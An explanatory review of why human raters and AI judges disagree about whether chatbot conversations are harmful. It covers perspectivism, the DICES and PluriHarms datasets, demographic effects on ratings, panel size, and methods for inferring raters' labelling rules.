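The rewriting may never be complete. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can only approximate full coverage, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Changing an AI judge's behaviour is also harder than editing a document. Detailed guidelines greatly increased human agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but a new policy barely changed the behaviour of most of the AI judges that Alloula and colleagues tested. Small clarifications should work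 better than reversals, since they seldom contradict what the judge learned in training.

### Who writes the policy

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values. In the lock example, the new sentence about hobbyists' books sets how much burglary risk is acceptable for the sake of people who are locked out or curious. The locksmith can estimate how much the description would help a burglar, but has no special authority on how much help is too much. Specialists can also disagree within their own field, as the two counselling experts did in *MHSafeEval*. A lock-picking forum and a home insurer could write opposite versions of the sentence, and a judge could apply either with perfect accuracy.

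Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least make the chosen belief visible, so people can object to it. They also warn that whoever chooses it may disregard minority views, especially if marginalised people have no part in the process. Alloula and colleagues give the example of alcohol, a subject considered unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but unremarkable elsewhere. A company in one of those countries could write its own policy and still enforce the standards of the American lab that trained its AI judge.

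Public consultation is one way to share the choice of policy. In Collective Constitutional AI, which He and colleagues describe, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the organisers kept the statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups they identified. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers filtered out many such conflicts, but a participant whose principle was left out could apply the final policy perfectly and still think that some of the resulting labels were wrong.

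## The view that contested cases have no single right label

Suppose the two raters who called the lock conversation unsafe have both had their homes burgled. They understand the policy and know as much about locks as the other three raters, but they care more about the risk of a burglary than about the convenience of someone locked out of his own home. A clearer policy could specify which label to give, but it wouldn't change their minds about the harm.

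Researchers who take this third view, often called perspectivism, think that when people disagree about a label, neither side has to be wrong. How harmful a text is depends partly on whom it affects and what those people value, so a split vote is information about people, like a survey result. Majority voting discards that information, and does so unevenly, because a group that makes up a tenth of every panel will lose every vote in which it stands alone.

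### How the argument developed

Aroyo and Welty made an early version of the argument in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), after collecting labels for medical text. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some people chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable.

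Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement among raters can reveal a vague sentence or overlapping categories, as well as a careless rater. They also found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because raters had to make choices they might not believe in. One set of guidelines counted a sentence as placing Monica Lewinsky in Washington, although it said she had come somewhere else to get away from Washington. Similarly, the detailed guidelines that raised agreement in the hate speech experiment may not have improved the labels.

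Aroyo and Welty record how many people chose each answer instead of assigning a single label, an approach they call "crowd truth". They claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but this goes too far for harm labels, because a slang term for a drug refers to that drug even if few raters know it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that whether an image contains a bird usually has one right answer, while whether a comment is toxic often has several plausible ones. She prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. She still counts labels caused by inattention as errors.

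Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two versions of the approach in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivism collects many opinions and then reduces them to one label, so an ordinary majority vote can qualify. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels when developers train and test the model. Only the strong version preserves the 0.4 in the lock example. Basile and colleagues want to avoid presenting the majority's opinion as objective advice.

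Minority answers are also worth keeping when a right answer exists, because majority voting can discard the answers of the people who know most about an item. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make this point in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, citing systems that wrongly label African American English as toxic or fail to recognise homophobic content. In the slang example, a single rater who knew the term would be right but lose the vote. An expert could settle that conversation, but not how much burglary risk is acceptable. Perspectivists often defend minority answers both because the minority may know more and because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but only the second reason supports the claim that a conversation has no single right label.

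### Asking people what they think

Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own opinions, so developers can see which items are contested. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, apply the method to requests people might send to an AI system. They asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to their own values. The instructions gave examples only for the two ends of the scale, a question about the weather and a request for help trafficking children. Most of the prompts fall between those extremes because the researchers think existing safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases. One example is a question about which objects academic studies most often document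 in self-harm incidents.

Descriptive labels are hard to interpret if the question is vague, since raters may be guessing what the developers want. Small changes in the question also affect the answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Raters who expect a "harmful" label to get somebody punished may likewise be reluctant to use it. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend telling raters what the labels are for.

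### What a judge should report

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model can represent many views. The definitions apply to language models in general, but each suggests a different output for a harm judge.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A judge that followed this literally would call the lock conversation unsafe 40% of the time, and a filter built on it would sometimes block and sometimes allow the same text. A more useful judge would report the share itself, for example that about 40% of American adults would call the conversation unsafe. The developers must name the population, because readers can't interpret the share without it.

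A steerably pluralistic model can take on a particular perspective when asked. A judge of this kind would predict how a named group, or even one person, would label the conversation. A forum for people who have experienced harassment could then ask how its own members would probably label it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that predictions based on broad categories can become stereotypes.

An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers. A judge could do the equivalent by flagging a case as contested, giving the main reasons on each side and passing it to a person. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) supports this, arguing that a real conflict of values should be visible to the people discussing it. The danger is false balance, where a fringe opinion appears to have as much support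 as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

A filter still has to block the text or let it through, and a training reward has to be a number. Sorensen and colleagues propose modelling each member of a "jury" separately and combining their scores with a welfare function:

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the score from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the geometric mean replaces it, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose five jurors score two answers to the lock question, from 0 for unacceptable to 1 for fully acceptable:

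| Answer | Jurors' scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| Vague | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Averaging favours the detailed answer, and the other two rules favour the vague one. The jurors' opinions can't determine which rule to use, so the developers have to make a value judgment even if they have a perfect record of the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues reply that majority voting is also a value judgment, which developers often adopt by default, and that an explicit rule is easier to contest.

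### Telling dissent from carelessness

Critics can object that a split among raters may be only noise. If everyone, on reflection, would call a conversation safe, but each rater slips 20% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least two of five raters will call it unsafe. The result will look like a genuine dispute. Adding raters won't solve this, because a panel of 1,000 would produce an unsafe share close to 0.2, which developers could mistake for a fifth of the public objecting.

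Perspectivists reply that dissent, unlike carelessness, usually follows a pattern. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates disagreement from reliability, which is how consistent a rater is, whatever their opinion. Developers can check reliability by showing a rater the same conversation twice or by adding control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of the 123 raters from one of their two collections of chatbot conversations, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

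Aroyo and Welty's test rejects a worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They leave out the least clear sentences first, so that workers are not penalized for being given unclear ones. The test protects a minority only if the panel includes at least two like-minded members. If a panel has only one person from the community that a conversation insults, that person may look exactly like a careless worker.

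Consistency checks also miss raters who are consistently wrong, such as those who don't know a slang term in the conversation. Plank calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge, and Basile and colleagues ask when it is possible at all. The objection is therefore strong for most datasets, which use three to five raters per conversation, and weaker for a large panel that has passed these checks. Even with such a panel, the measured share of raters who label a conversation unsafe will contain some error.

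### Who is on the panel

The share of raters who call a conversation unsafe also depends on whom the developers recruit. Suppose that a fifth of a population has experienced online harassment, and that 80% of them call a conversation unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. The share across the whole population is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.40. If the developers recruit equal numbers from the two groups, the share rises to 0.55 and the majority label changes from "safe" to "unsafe", although the judgments within each group are the same.

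Real panels differ from the public in similar ways. For the DICES collection with 123 raters, all in the United States, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnic group. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the panel's average is not an estimate of American opinion. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a popular site for hiring raters, are disproportionately white and young. Small panels are also imprecise. If two of five randomly chosen people call something unsafe, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 5% to 85% of the public agreeing with them.

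Fleisig and colleagues, who broadly support perspectivism, argue that recruiting raters by demographic group isn't enough. Demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement, and on hate speech, raters' opinions about whether toxic content is a problem also help to predict their labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher make the related point that belonging to a marginalised group is different from having the knowledge that makes a dissenting answer valuable. Repeatedly asking small groups for labels can also burden them without improving the service they get.

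Fleisig and colleagues propose that developers choose openly whether a panel should be "democratic", "expert-driven" or something in between. For example, everyone in a community should have a say in its norms, but medical questions need doctors. They count lived experience as expertise, so people who have faced a type of abuse might get more weight in judging it.

This advice is sensible, but it gives whoever picks the panel much the same power as whoever writes a policy. Critics need to know who was on a panel to object to it, so Fleisig and colleagues want developers to publish how they selected and filtered raters.

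### Harms that opinion should not settle

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept that humanity has no single set of values but reject the idea that AI should therefore reflect whatever values people hold. They want a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values only above it. Their example is bribery. Where informal payments are normal, a model tuned to local preferences would come under pressure to help arrange them. Raters in such a place might likewise label a guide to bribing a building inspector as safe for a harm judge to learn from, without input from the people who would later live in the building.

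Sorensen and colleagues already allow for top-down limits, such as safety rules, on what counts as a reasonable answer. Kazeev and Phan reply that researchers treat these limits as secondary. Fleisig and colleagues similarly complain that perspectivist work often leaves the limits of acceptable disagreement unstated. They write that a painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but never "cat". Deciding which labels are as wrong as "cat" is much harder for hate speech, and they recommend doing so before labelling begins.

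Most of the dispute is therefore about where to set the floor. The share of raters who call a text unsafe can't settle this, because a low share might mean that the text is harmless or that most raters are prejudiced against the people it harms. Kazeev and Phan's own floor has a similar problem because it includes lawfulness, and they acknowledge that some laws are unjust and that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Whoever sets the floor is writing a policy, and careful readers can disagree about how to apply it.

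### Tailoring the judge to each user

If people legitimately differ about harm, each user could have a judge that applies their own standards. Suppose a lock collector sees no harm in any description of lock-picking, and his judge learns to approve them all. The collector can decide what he is comfortable reading, but a burglary would harm someone else, who had no say in his settings.

Fleisig and colleagues conclude that personalisation changes the problem without solving it, because somebody must still decide when it is appropriate. Personalisation is easiest to defend when any harm would fall on the user, as with crude jokes or graphic descriptions of surgery. Even then, a user in a crisis might choose settings that put them in danger.

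*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-tier system in which users can adjust a model only within limits set by their organisation and by national or international rules. Under this system, a harm judge would apply a written policy at the outer limits and use predictions of people's opinions only inside them. The lock collector could turn off warnings about crude language, but his preferences would not decide how much help the model gives a burglar.

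## How much people disagree, and whether the differences follow groups

The argument for keeping split votes depends on attentive raters disagreeing often. Many perspectivists also expect the disagreement to follow groups, so that having too few women or too few Indians on a panel would change the labels. A judge that imitated a person from a demographic profile would work only if the person's group predicted their answers. Raters could disagree a lot without any difference between groups, and groups could differ on average even if a person's group revealed little about their answers.

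Most datasets have too few raters per item to test any of this, but DICES and PluriHarms have about a hundred.

### The DICES chats

Aroyo and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, took the chats for DICES from a collection in which people had tried to provoke an early chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each chat has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. In the main dataset, DICES-350, 123 American raters each read all 350 chats. After 19 were removed for poor work, 104 raters and 36,400 verdicts remained. The panel is roughly balanced by ethnicity, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. The researchers also aimed for balance by age, but 49 of the 104 raters belong to Generation Z.

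Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A rater's verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, and "unsure" if they answered "unsure" to at least one and "yes" to none. Just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

This rule makes it easy to call a chat "unsafe" by accident. A rater who had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would call 15% of harmless chats unsafe. The rule also hides some disagreement, since a rater who objects to bias and another who objects to misinformation both count as saying "unsafe".

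One of Google's in-house specialists in trust and safety, the field concerned with abuse on online platforms, also labelled each chat, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of chats. On 30% only the expert said "unsafe", and on 4% only the crowd's majority did. The sample was meant to contain about equal numbers of safe and unsafe chats. If the experts called exactly half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority called 24% unsafe, and the kappa between the expert and crowd labels is 0.32.

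It is surprising that the crowd was more lenient than the experts, because the rule turns one "yes" in 16 into "unsafe". Majority voting may explain part of this. The crowd was more lenient in nearly all the mismatches, so a lower threshold for "unsafe", such as a third of raters, would probably have brought it closer to the experts.

People who think a policy determines the correct label would side with the experts, who write the guidelines that raters follow. A perspectivist could instead treat the experts as one more group of raters.

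The second collection, DICES-990, has 990 chats from the same source. Its 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, each read only some of the chats, so each chat has 60 to 70 ratings. Raters answered 24 questions instead of 16, and the chats have no expert safety labels.

The topics of the chats limit what DICES can show. In DICES-350, about 22% of the chats concern race, 14% politics, 10% gender, and 7% each misinformation and medicine. Experts rated more than 40% of the chats benign, and most of those are banter. Few of the chats require technical knowledge to judge. A reply that explains how to break into a computer network might instead divide raters because many of them wouldn't know whether the instructions work.

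### The rater matters about as much as the chat

The overall figures for DICES-350 don't show how much people disagreed, because they would be the same if all 104 raters had called the same third of the chats unsafe. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the chat from the effect of the rater. They combined both collections, which gave them about 100,000 verdicts from 252 raters on 1,340 chats.

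Their model places each verdict on a hidden scale that runs from safe to unsafe:

position = baseline + chat + rater + noise

The chat term is high for chats that most people find unsafe. The rater term is high for people who are strict about everything. Two cut-off points then turn the position into "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe". In this version, the published estimates imply that differences between chats account for about 32% of the variation in position, and differences in rater strictness for about 28%. The remaining 40% is noise, which here includes both carelessness and a rater's particular reaction to a particular chat. The model can't separate the two because raters generally judged a chat only once.

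Ratings therefore depended almost as much on the rater as on the chat. That is a lot of disagreement among raters who had passed a quality check, although people designed these chats to provoke a bad reply. Neither DICES nor PluriHarms shows how often people would disagree about ordinary conversations.

### How PluriHarms measured the middle of the scale

DICES samples the conversations that the provocations happened to produce, while Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to find disagreement. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to plainly harmful. They showed the model examples of what the middle of the scale should look like, including a question about opening basic locks with everyday items, which is similar to the lock conversation in earlier sections.

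A search algorithm then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts. The target was to take 64% of the 150 from the three middle levels and 1% from each end, while covering many kinds of harm.

Li and colleagues recruited 108 Americans through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and dropped eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 rated every prompt, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. They also rated six extra prompts that should have been easy to judge. The three harmful prompts averaged 92 out of 100 and the three harmless ones averaged 7, so the raters as a group understood the scale.

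Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm, with a correlation of 0.59. People's ratings varied most at middle to high levels of intended harm, from 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts was about objects used in self-harm incidents.

Li and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information explained the ratings. They described each prompt by 64 features, such as whether it involved harm to children, and each rater by 13 traits. Ten of the traits were demographic, and three were condensed from questionnaires on values, morals, empathy and familiarity with AI.

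| Information used | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Rater's traits | 2.3% |
| Rater's traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Prompt's features | 27.3% |
| Prompt's features and rater's traits | 30.7% |

People who used social media more, or who had encountered more abuse online, gave higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. The selection procedure, which drops predictors that add too little, did not keep race, income, sexual orientation or the importance of religion as predictors on their own.

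### Why the design holds the trait figure down

A rater's age or income is the same for all 150 of their ratings, so on its own it can only explain why one person's average is higher than another's. Suppose one rater gives 80 to every prompt about drugs and 20 to every prompt about crude jokes, and another rater does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, both raters average 50. They disagree by 60 points on every prompt, but a trait could explain that disagreement only if its effect depended on the subject.

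Li and colleagues give a related but partial explanation, that most of the variation is between prompts, which raters' traits can't explain. They chose prompts ranging from harmless to harmful, which gives an advantage to any model given the prompt. Using a language model's internal representation of each prompt, they estimated that a model of this kind could in practice explain at most 39% of the variation from the prompt alone. If that is about right, roughly 60% of the variation comes from people rating the same prompt differently. Traits explain about 4% of this within-prompt variation, or 11% when their combinations are included.

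Li and colleagues also tested whether raters' traits change how they react to particular harms. This analysis would detect a difference like the one between the two raters in the example. They found 21 statistically significant effects, but all were small, at most 0.036 standard deviations. For example, White raters' scores rose slightly more than other raters' when a prompt involved harm to children, crime or self-harm. A model that included these effects still explained only about 30% of the variation.

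The result for race is weak evidence either way. Because most of the raters were White, Li and colleagues combined everyone else into one group. If some of the groups within it are stricter than White raters and some more lenient, the differences can cancel out. Homan and colleagues found that pattern in DICES.

### Whether groups differ on average

One chat in DICES sharply divided Black and White raters. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the chat unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters said "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Their suggested explanation, the history of racist violence against Black Americans, is plausible.

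The example can't show that such gaps are common. The groups are so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues also picked this chat as an illustration, and among 350 chats, chance alone would produce several gaps this wide.

A better test uses all the chats. The simpler of Homan and colleagues' demographic models adds race, gender, age, education and data collection round to the equation above, and estimates how much stricter or more lenient each group is when the other traits are equal. The table gives the published ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means more "unsafe" verdicts. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group is stricter than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group, which would be 50% if the groups did not differ. It is calculated from the ratios and the spread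 between raters in the same model.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio (95% interval) | Chance of being stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 81% |
| Indigenous | White | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 74% |
| Latine | White | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 58% |
| Black | White | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 54% |
| East Asian | White | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 31% |
| Women | Men | 1.25 (0.98–1.59) | 57% |

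Some groups clearly differ on average. South Asian and Indigenous raters were stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were more lenient. Younger raters were stricter than older ones. For Black raters, Latine raters and women, the intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The South Asian figure is the largest, but part of it may reflect a difference between raters in India and the United States. Many of the DICES-990 raters lived in India, and the model has no term for country. Raters in the two countries may have had different norms, been hired differently or understood the questions differently.

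These results seem to conflict with the summary by Homan and colleagues, who describe the effect of race as weak alone and strong in combination with gender. Their summary relies on a second model, which lets the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and round of collection. In such a model, the figure for race alone measures racial differences only among people in the reference categories, such as men in the first round, so it can be small even when racial groups differ on average.

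The evidence for the combinations is weaker than the word "strong" suggests. The second model has 35 terms that combine two demographic traits, and only one has a 95% interval that excludes zero effect. Chance alone would produce about one or two. That term shows East Asian women being more lenient than their ethnicity and gender separately would predict, and the pattern recurs in the subset of chats with expert severity ratings. The paper also emphasises South Asian women, but the interval for that combination includes zero effect.

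Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to call content unsafe. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, or no difference, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels.

They also suggest that raters of colour react more strongly to severe harm. The estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a chat unsafe rose from 11% in the first round to 63% in the third, which included more unsafe chats. For White raters it rose from 7% to 13%. But the two rounds had mostly different raters, different chats and different sets of questions, and only the first recruited in India. When Homan and colleagues measured severity by the experts' ratings instead of by round, the difference was clear only for the ten Indigenous raters.

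### Which differences carry over to other studies

Earlier studies of toxic posts, which Homan and colleagues cite, suggest that group differences depend on the content. Sap and colleagues found that raters' demographics were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive, but less related to their ratings of vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Similarly, Black and White raters differed by 34 points on the lynching chat, although Black raters were barely stricter over all the chats. The usual age pattern also reversed on that chat, with 67% of the oldest group calling it unsafe and only 55% of Generation Z. A group's average strictness can therefore be a poor guide to how it rates a particular chat.

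Effects can also change direction between studies. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 raters judge social media comments and found that people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call a comment toxic. In PluriHarms, raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. The two studies used different questions and materials, so both results may be correct, but a developer can't assume that an effect found in one dataset will hold in another.

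Researchers have begun to collect similar ratings in other countries and for other media. In D3CODE, 4,309 raters in 21 countries labelled 4,554 items for offensiveness. DIVE, which Li and colleagues describe as a dataset on pluralism, covers text-to-image models. PluriHarms and DICES-350 have only American raters, and DICES-990 has raters only from the United States and India, so the results above don't show how much opinions about chatbots differ across the rest of the world.

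### Why a group predicts a person poorly

The lynching chat is about as favourable a case for group prediction as DICES offers. If a judge guessed that all 48 Black and White raters called it unsafe, it would be right 25 times, or 52%. If it guessed "unsafe" only for the Black raters, it would be right 32 times, or 67%. It would still be wrong about one rater in three, despite the 34-point gap between the two groups.

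Average strictness usually varies more within demographic groups than between them. In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, the typical difference between a rater and the average of their own group is 0.90 on the hidden scale. The average gap is 0.22 between women and men, and 0.13 between Black and White raters. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore helps very little in predicting her strictness (see the 57% in the table). The gap is larger than the spread only for South Asian raters, at 1.12, and even then about one in five comparisons between individual raters goes the other way.

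The PluriHarms figures lead to the same conclusion. Traits alone explain 2.3% of the variation, which reduces the typical error in guessing a single rating by about 1%. Including combinations of traits reduces the error by 3.5%, and knowing the features of the prompt reduces it by about 15%. Li and colleagues call the contribution of traits systematic, which is fair because it improves the model's statistical fit across 15,000 ratings, but it barely helps predict any one of them.

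Language models given a person's own earlier ratings predicted that person's new ones better than models given the panel's average, so the individual differences aren't only noise. People seem to have fairly stable standards that their age, race and politics barely predict.

Group averages still matter for recruitment, because the make-up of a panel affects its majority labels. But adding two raters from a group to a small panel doesn't capture that group's opinion, because two people from the same group can easily differ more than the averages of two groups do.

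Groups can also differ in how much their members agree with each other, but which group agrees most depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, the family of statistics that includes kappa. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The two measures may give different results because raters in a group that usually says "safe" will often match by chance, as in the mostly safe pool described earlier.

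### How many raters a stable result needs

The dataset's 36,400 verdicts come from only 104 people. If a panel happens to include several very strict raters, they will be strict on every chat, and adding chats won't correct the resulting error.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. Working from datasets that include DICES-350, they simulated a comparison between two AI models:

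1. They drew chats and raters at random from the real data to form a reference panel.
2. They drew a second set of raters for the same chats and treated their answers as those of model A, which therefore imitates people as well as possible.
3. They produced model B in the same way but randomly altered some of its answers, so it was always worse than A.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of chats and raters, and checked whether a standard significance test could tell that A was better.

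They scored the models in several ways. One was accuracy against the majority label (strictly, the most common one). Another was the average distance between a model's split of votes and the reference panel's split. These are the smallest numbers of ratings that gave a significant result for DICES when the simulation kept track of each rater across chats:

| Model B's altered answers | Score | Ratings needed | Raters per chat |
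|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Accuracy against the majority label | 5,000 | 40 |
| 30% | Distance between splits | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20% | Accuracy against the majority label | Not significant even at 50,000 | – |
| 20% | Distance between splits | 2,500 | 100 |

When 30% of the answers were altered, comparing the splits in raters' votes took only ten chats to show that one model was worse, as long as 100 people rated each chat. Comparing accuracy took 125 chats with 40 raters each, because the majority label doesn't show how close each vote was. When 20% were altered, comparing accuracy never revealed the difference.

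When Pandita and colleagues instead drew a new set of raters for every chat, as if nobody had rated more than one, detecting the 20% change with accuracy as the metric took 25,000 ratings. Ignoring that the same people rate many chats therefore makes a result look more certain than it is. Earlier work by some of the same researchers treated ratings as independent and concluded that up to 1,000 ratings with more than ten raters per item could capture the full range of human answers.

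The number of ratings needed depends heavily on the data. For a collection of toxic comments with about five raters each, 500 ratings with one rater per comment were enough to detect the 30% change using accuracy. That rose to 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the batches in which people had rated the comments. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for the comments, and they suggest the small number of raters may be the reason. Small panels probably make comparisons look easier because repeated draws from five people can't reproduce the variety of a hundred.

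Pandita and colleagues compared AI models and left demographic groups to future work, but comparing groups takes even more people. On a single chat that divides opinion about evenly, a study needs about 390 people in each of two groups to detect a 10-point gap between them, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection. DICES-350 has about 25 people in each ethnic group.

With 25 raters in each group and the spread that Homan and colleagues found, the margin of error on the difference in average strictness between the groups is about 0.5 on the hidden scale, however many chats the raters read. That is more than twice the estimated gap between women and men.

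Homan and colleagues therefore recommend that, if money is short, each rater should judge fewer items so that more raters can judge each one. A thousand raters judging 35 chats each would produce about as many verdicts as DICES-350 and measure group averages about three times as precisely, but recruiting and checking ten times as many people would cost more.

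## Why raters disagree: mistakes, unclear rules, missing knowledge and different values

Recruiting more raters shows more precisely how much people disagree about a conversation, but it doesn't show why. In the lock conversation, each "unsafe" vote could come from a mistake, an unclear rule, missing knowledge or the rater's values, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Cause | Why a rater might call the lock conversation unsafe | Remedy |
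|---|---|---|
| Mistake | He judged the user's question instead of the chatbot's reply | Quality control |
| Unclear rule | He thinks "materially help" covers any correct instructions | A clearer policy |
| Missing knowledge | He overestimates how far general steps would get a beginner | A specialist |
| Different values | He thinks a small risk of burglary outweighs the convenience of people locked out | A decision about whose view counts |

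Developers can't tell from a split vote alone why raters disagreed, and the wrong remedy can do harm. If they mistake a difference in values for carelessness, they will retrain or drop the dissenters until the remaining raters agree, even though the people who objected still object. They can also make the opposite mistake and preserve careless errors as though they were opinions.

### Learning a rater's rules from their labels

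Developers could ask raters to explain their labels, but people will readily explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One praised a swapped response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Some people probably noticed a swap but did not object, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, but their justifications would mislead a developer just as much. Participants judged quality rather than harm, so the 9% may not carry over to harm labels.

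Oesterling and colleagues instead infer a rater's reasons from the labels alone. Their method, Annotator Policy Models, which they developed at Apple, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the safety-related concepts in a set of texts, and the researchers merge near-duplicates into one vocabulary.
2. A model marks which concepts each text contains. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as "weaponry" or "model: asks a follow-up question", with no judgment about whether the text is harmful.
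3. An algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's "unsafe" labels from the concepts.
4. The researchers compare two sets of rules and list the rules that appear in only one.

For example, they learned rules from GPT-4o's labels on texts about drugs and weapons. A text is unsafe under these rules if it mentions weaponry, mentions both substances and harm, or fits one of several other combinations. Any other text counts as safe. The rules only describe unsafe texts because it is much easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that could make it safe.

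Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on a known difference. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered this difference from the labels. They then learned rules for five AI judges on two public datasets. The rules gave the same label as the judge on 71% to 83% of new texts. The abstract reports more than 80% accuracy, but only two of the ten rule sets clearly exceed that. The rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the judges had labeled unsafe.

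A rule can fit a rater's labels without being the rater's reason for them. In one dataset, the rules fitted to GPT-4o's labels count any text that mentions vaccination as unsafe. GPT-4o almost certainly doesn't apply that rule. The few texts about vaccination were probably mostly requests for misinformation, so the topic alone predicted the label.

### What the rules showed on DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then learned one set of rules for each human rater in DICES-350 and another from the expert labels, and looked for rules that appeared only in the raters' sets. They describe three patterns.

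Some raters called a chat unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was harmless. The instructions asked about the reply, so this was a mistake. Better instructions or training should make it less common.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Experts labeled such replies safe, but a chatbot that responds to a bigoted remark by talking about the weather might seem to accept it.

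A third pattern concerns follow-up questions. The DICES chatbot is friendly and noncommittal, and often responds to a harmful topic by asking the user to say more. The experts labeled these replies safe too, but some raters thought they encouraged the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues attribute the last two patterns to an unclear policy, which didn't say whether changing the subject or asking a question was acceptable. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of these raters may also think a chatbot ought to challenge bigotry. Clarifying the policy would bring their labels into line without changing that opinion. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an unclear rule and a difference in values is often blurry.

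The paper gives examples of the patterns but doesn't count how many raters show each one. Its accuracy figures come from AI judges and from the datasets' own labels, so they don't show how well the rules fit individual people, each of whom labelled only 350 chats. The paper counts all 123 raters, so its analysis may include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work, and some of the misreadings may be theirs.

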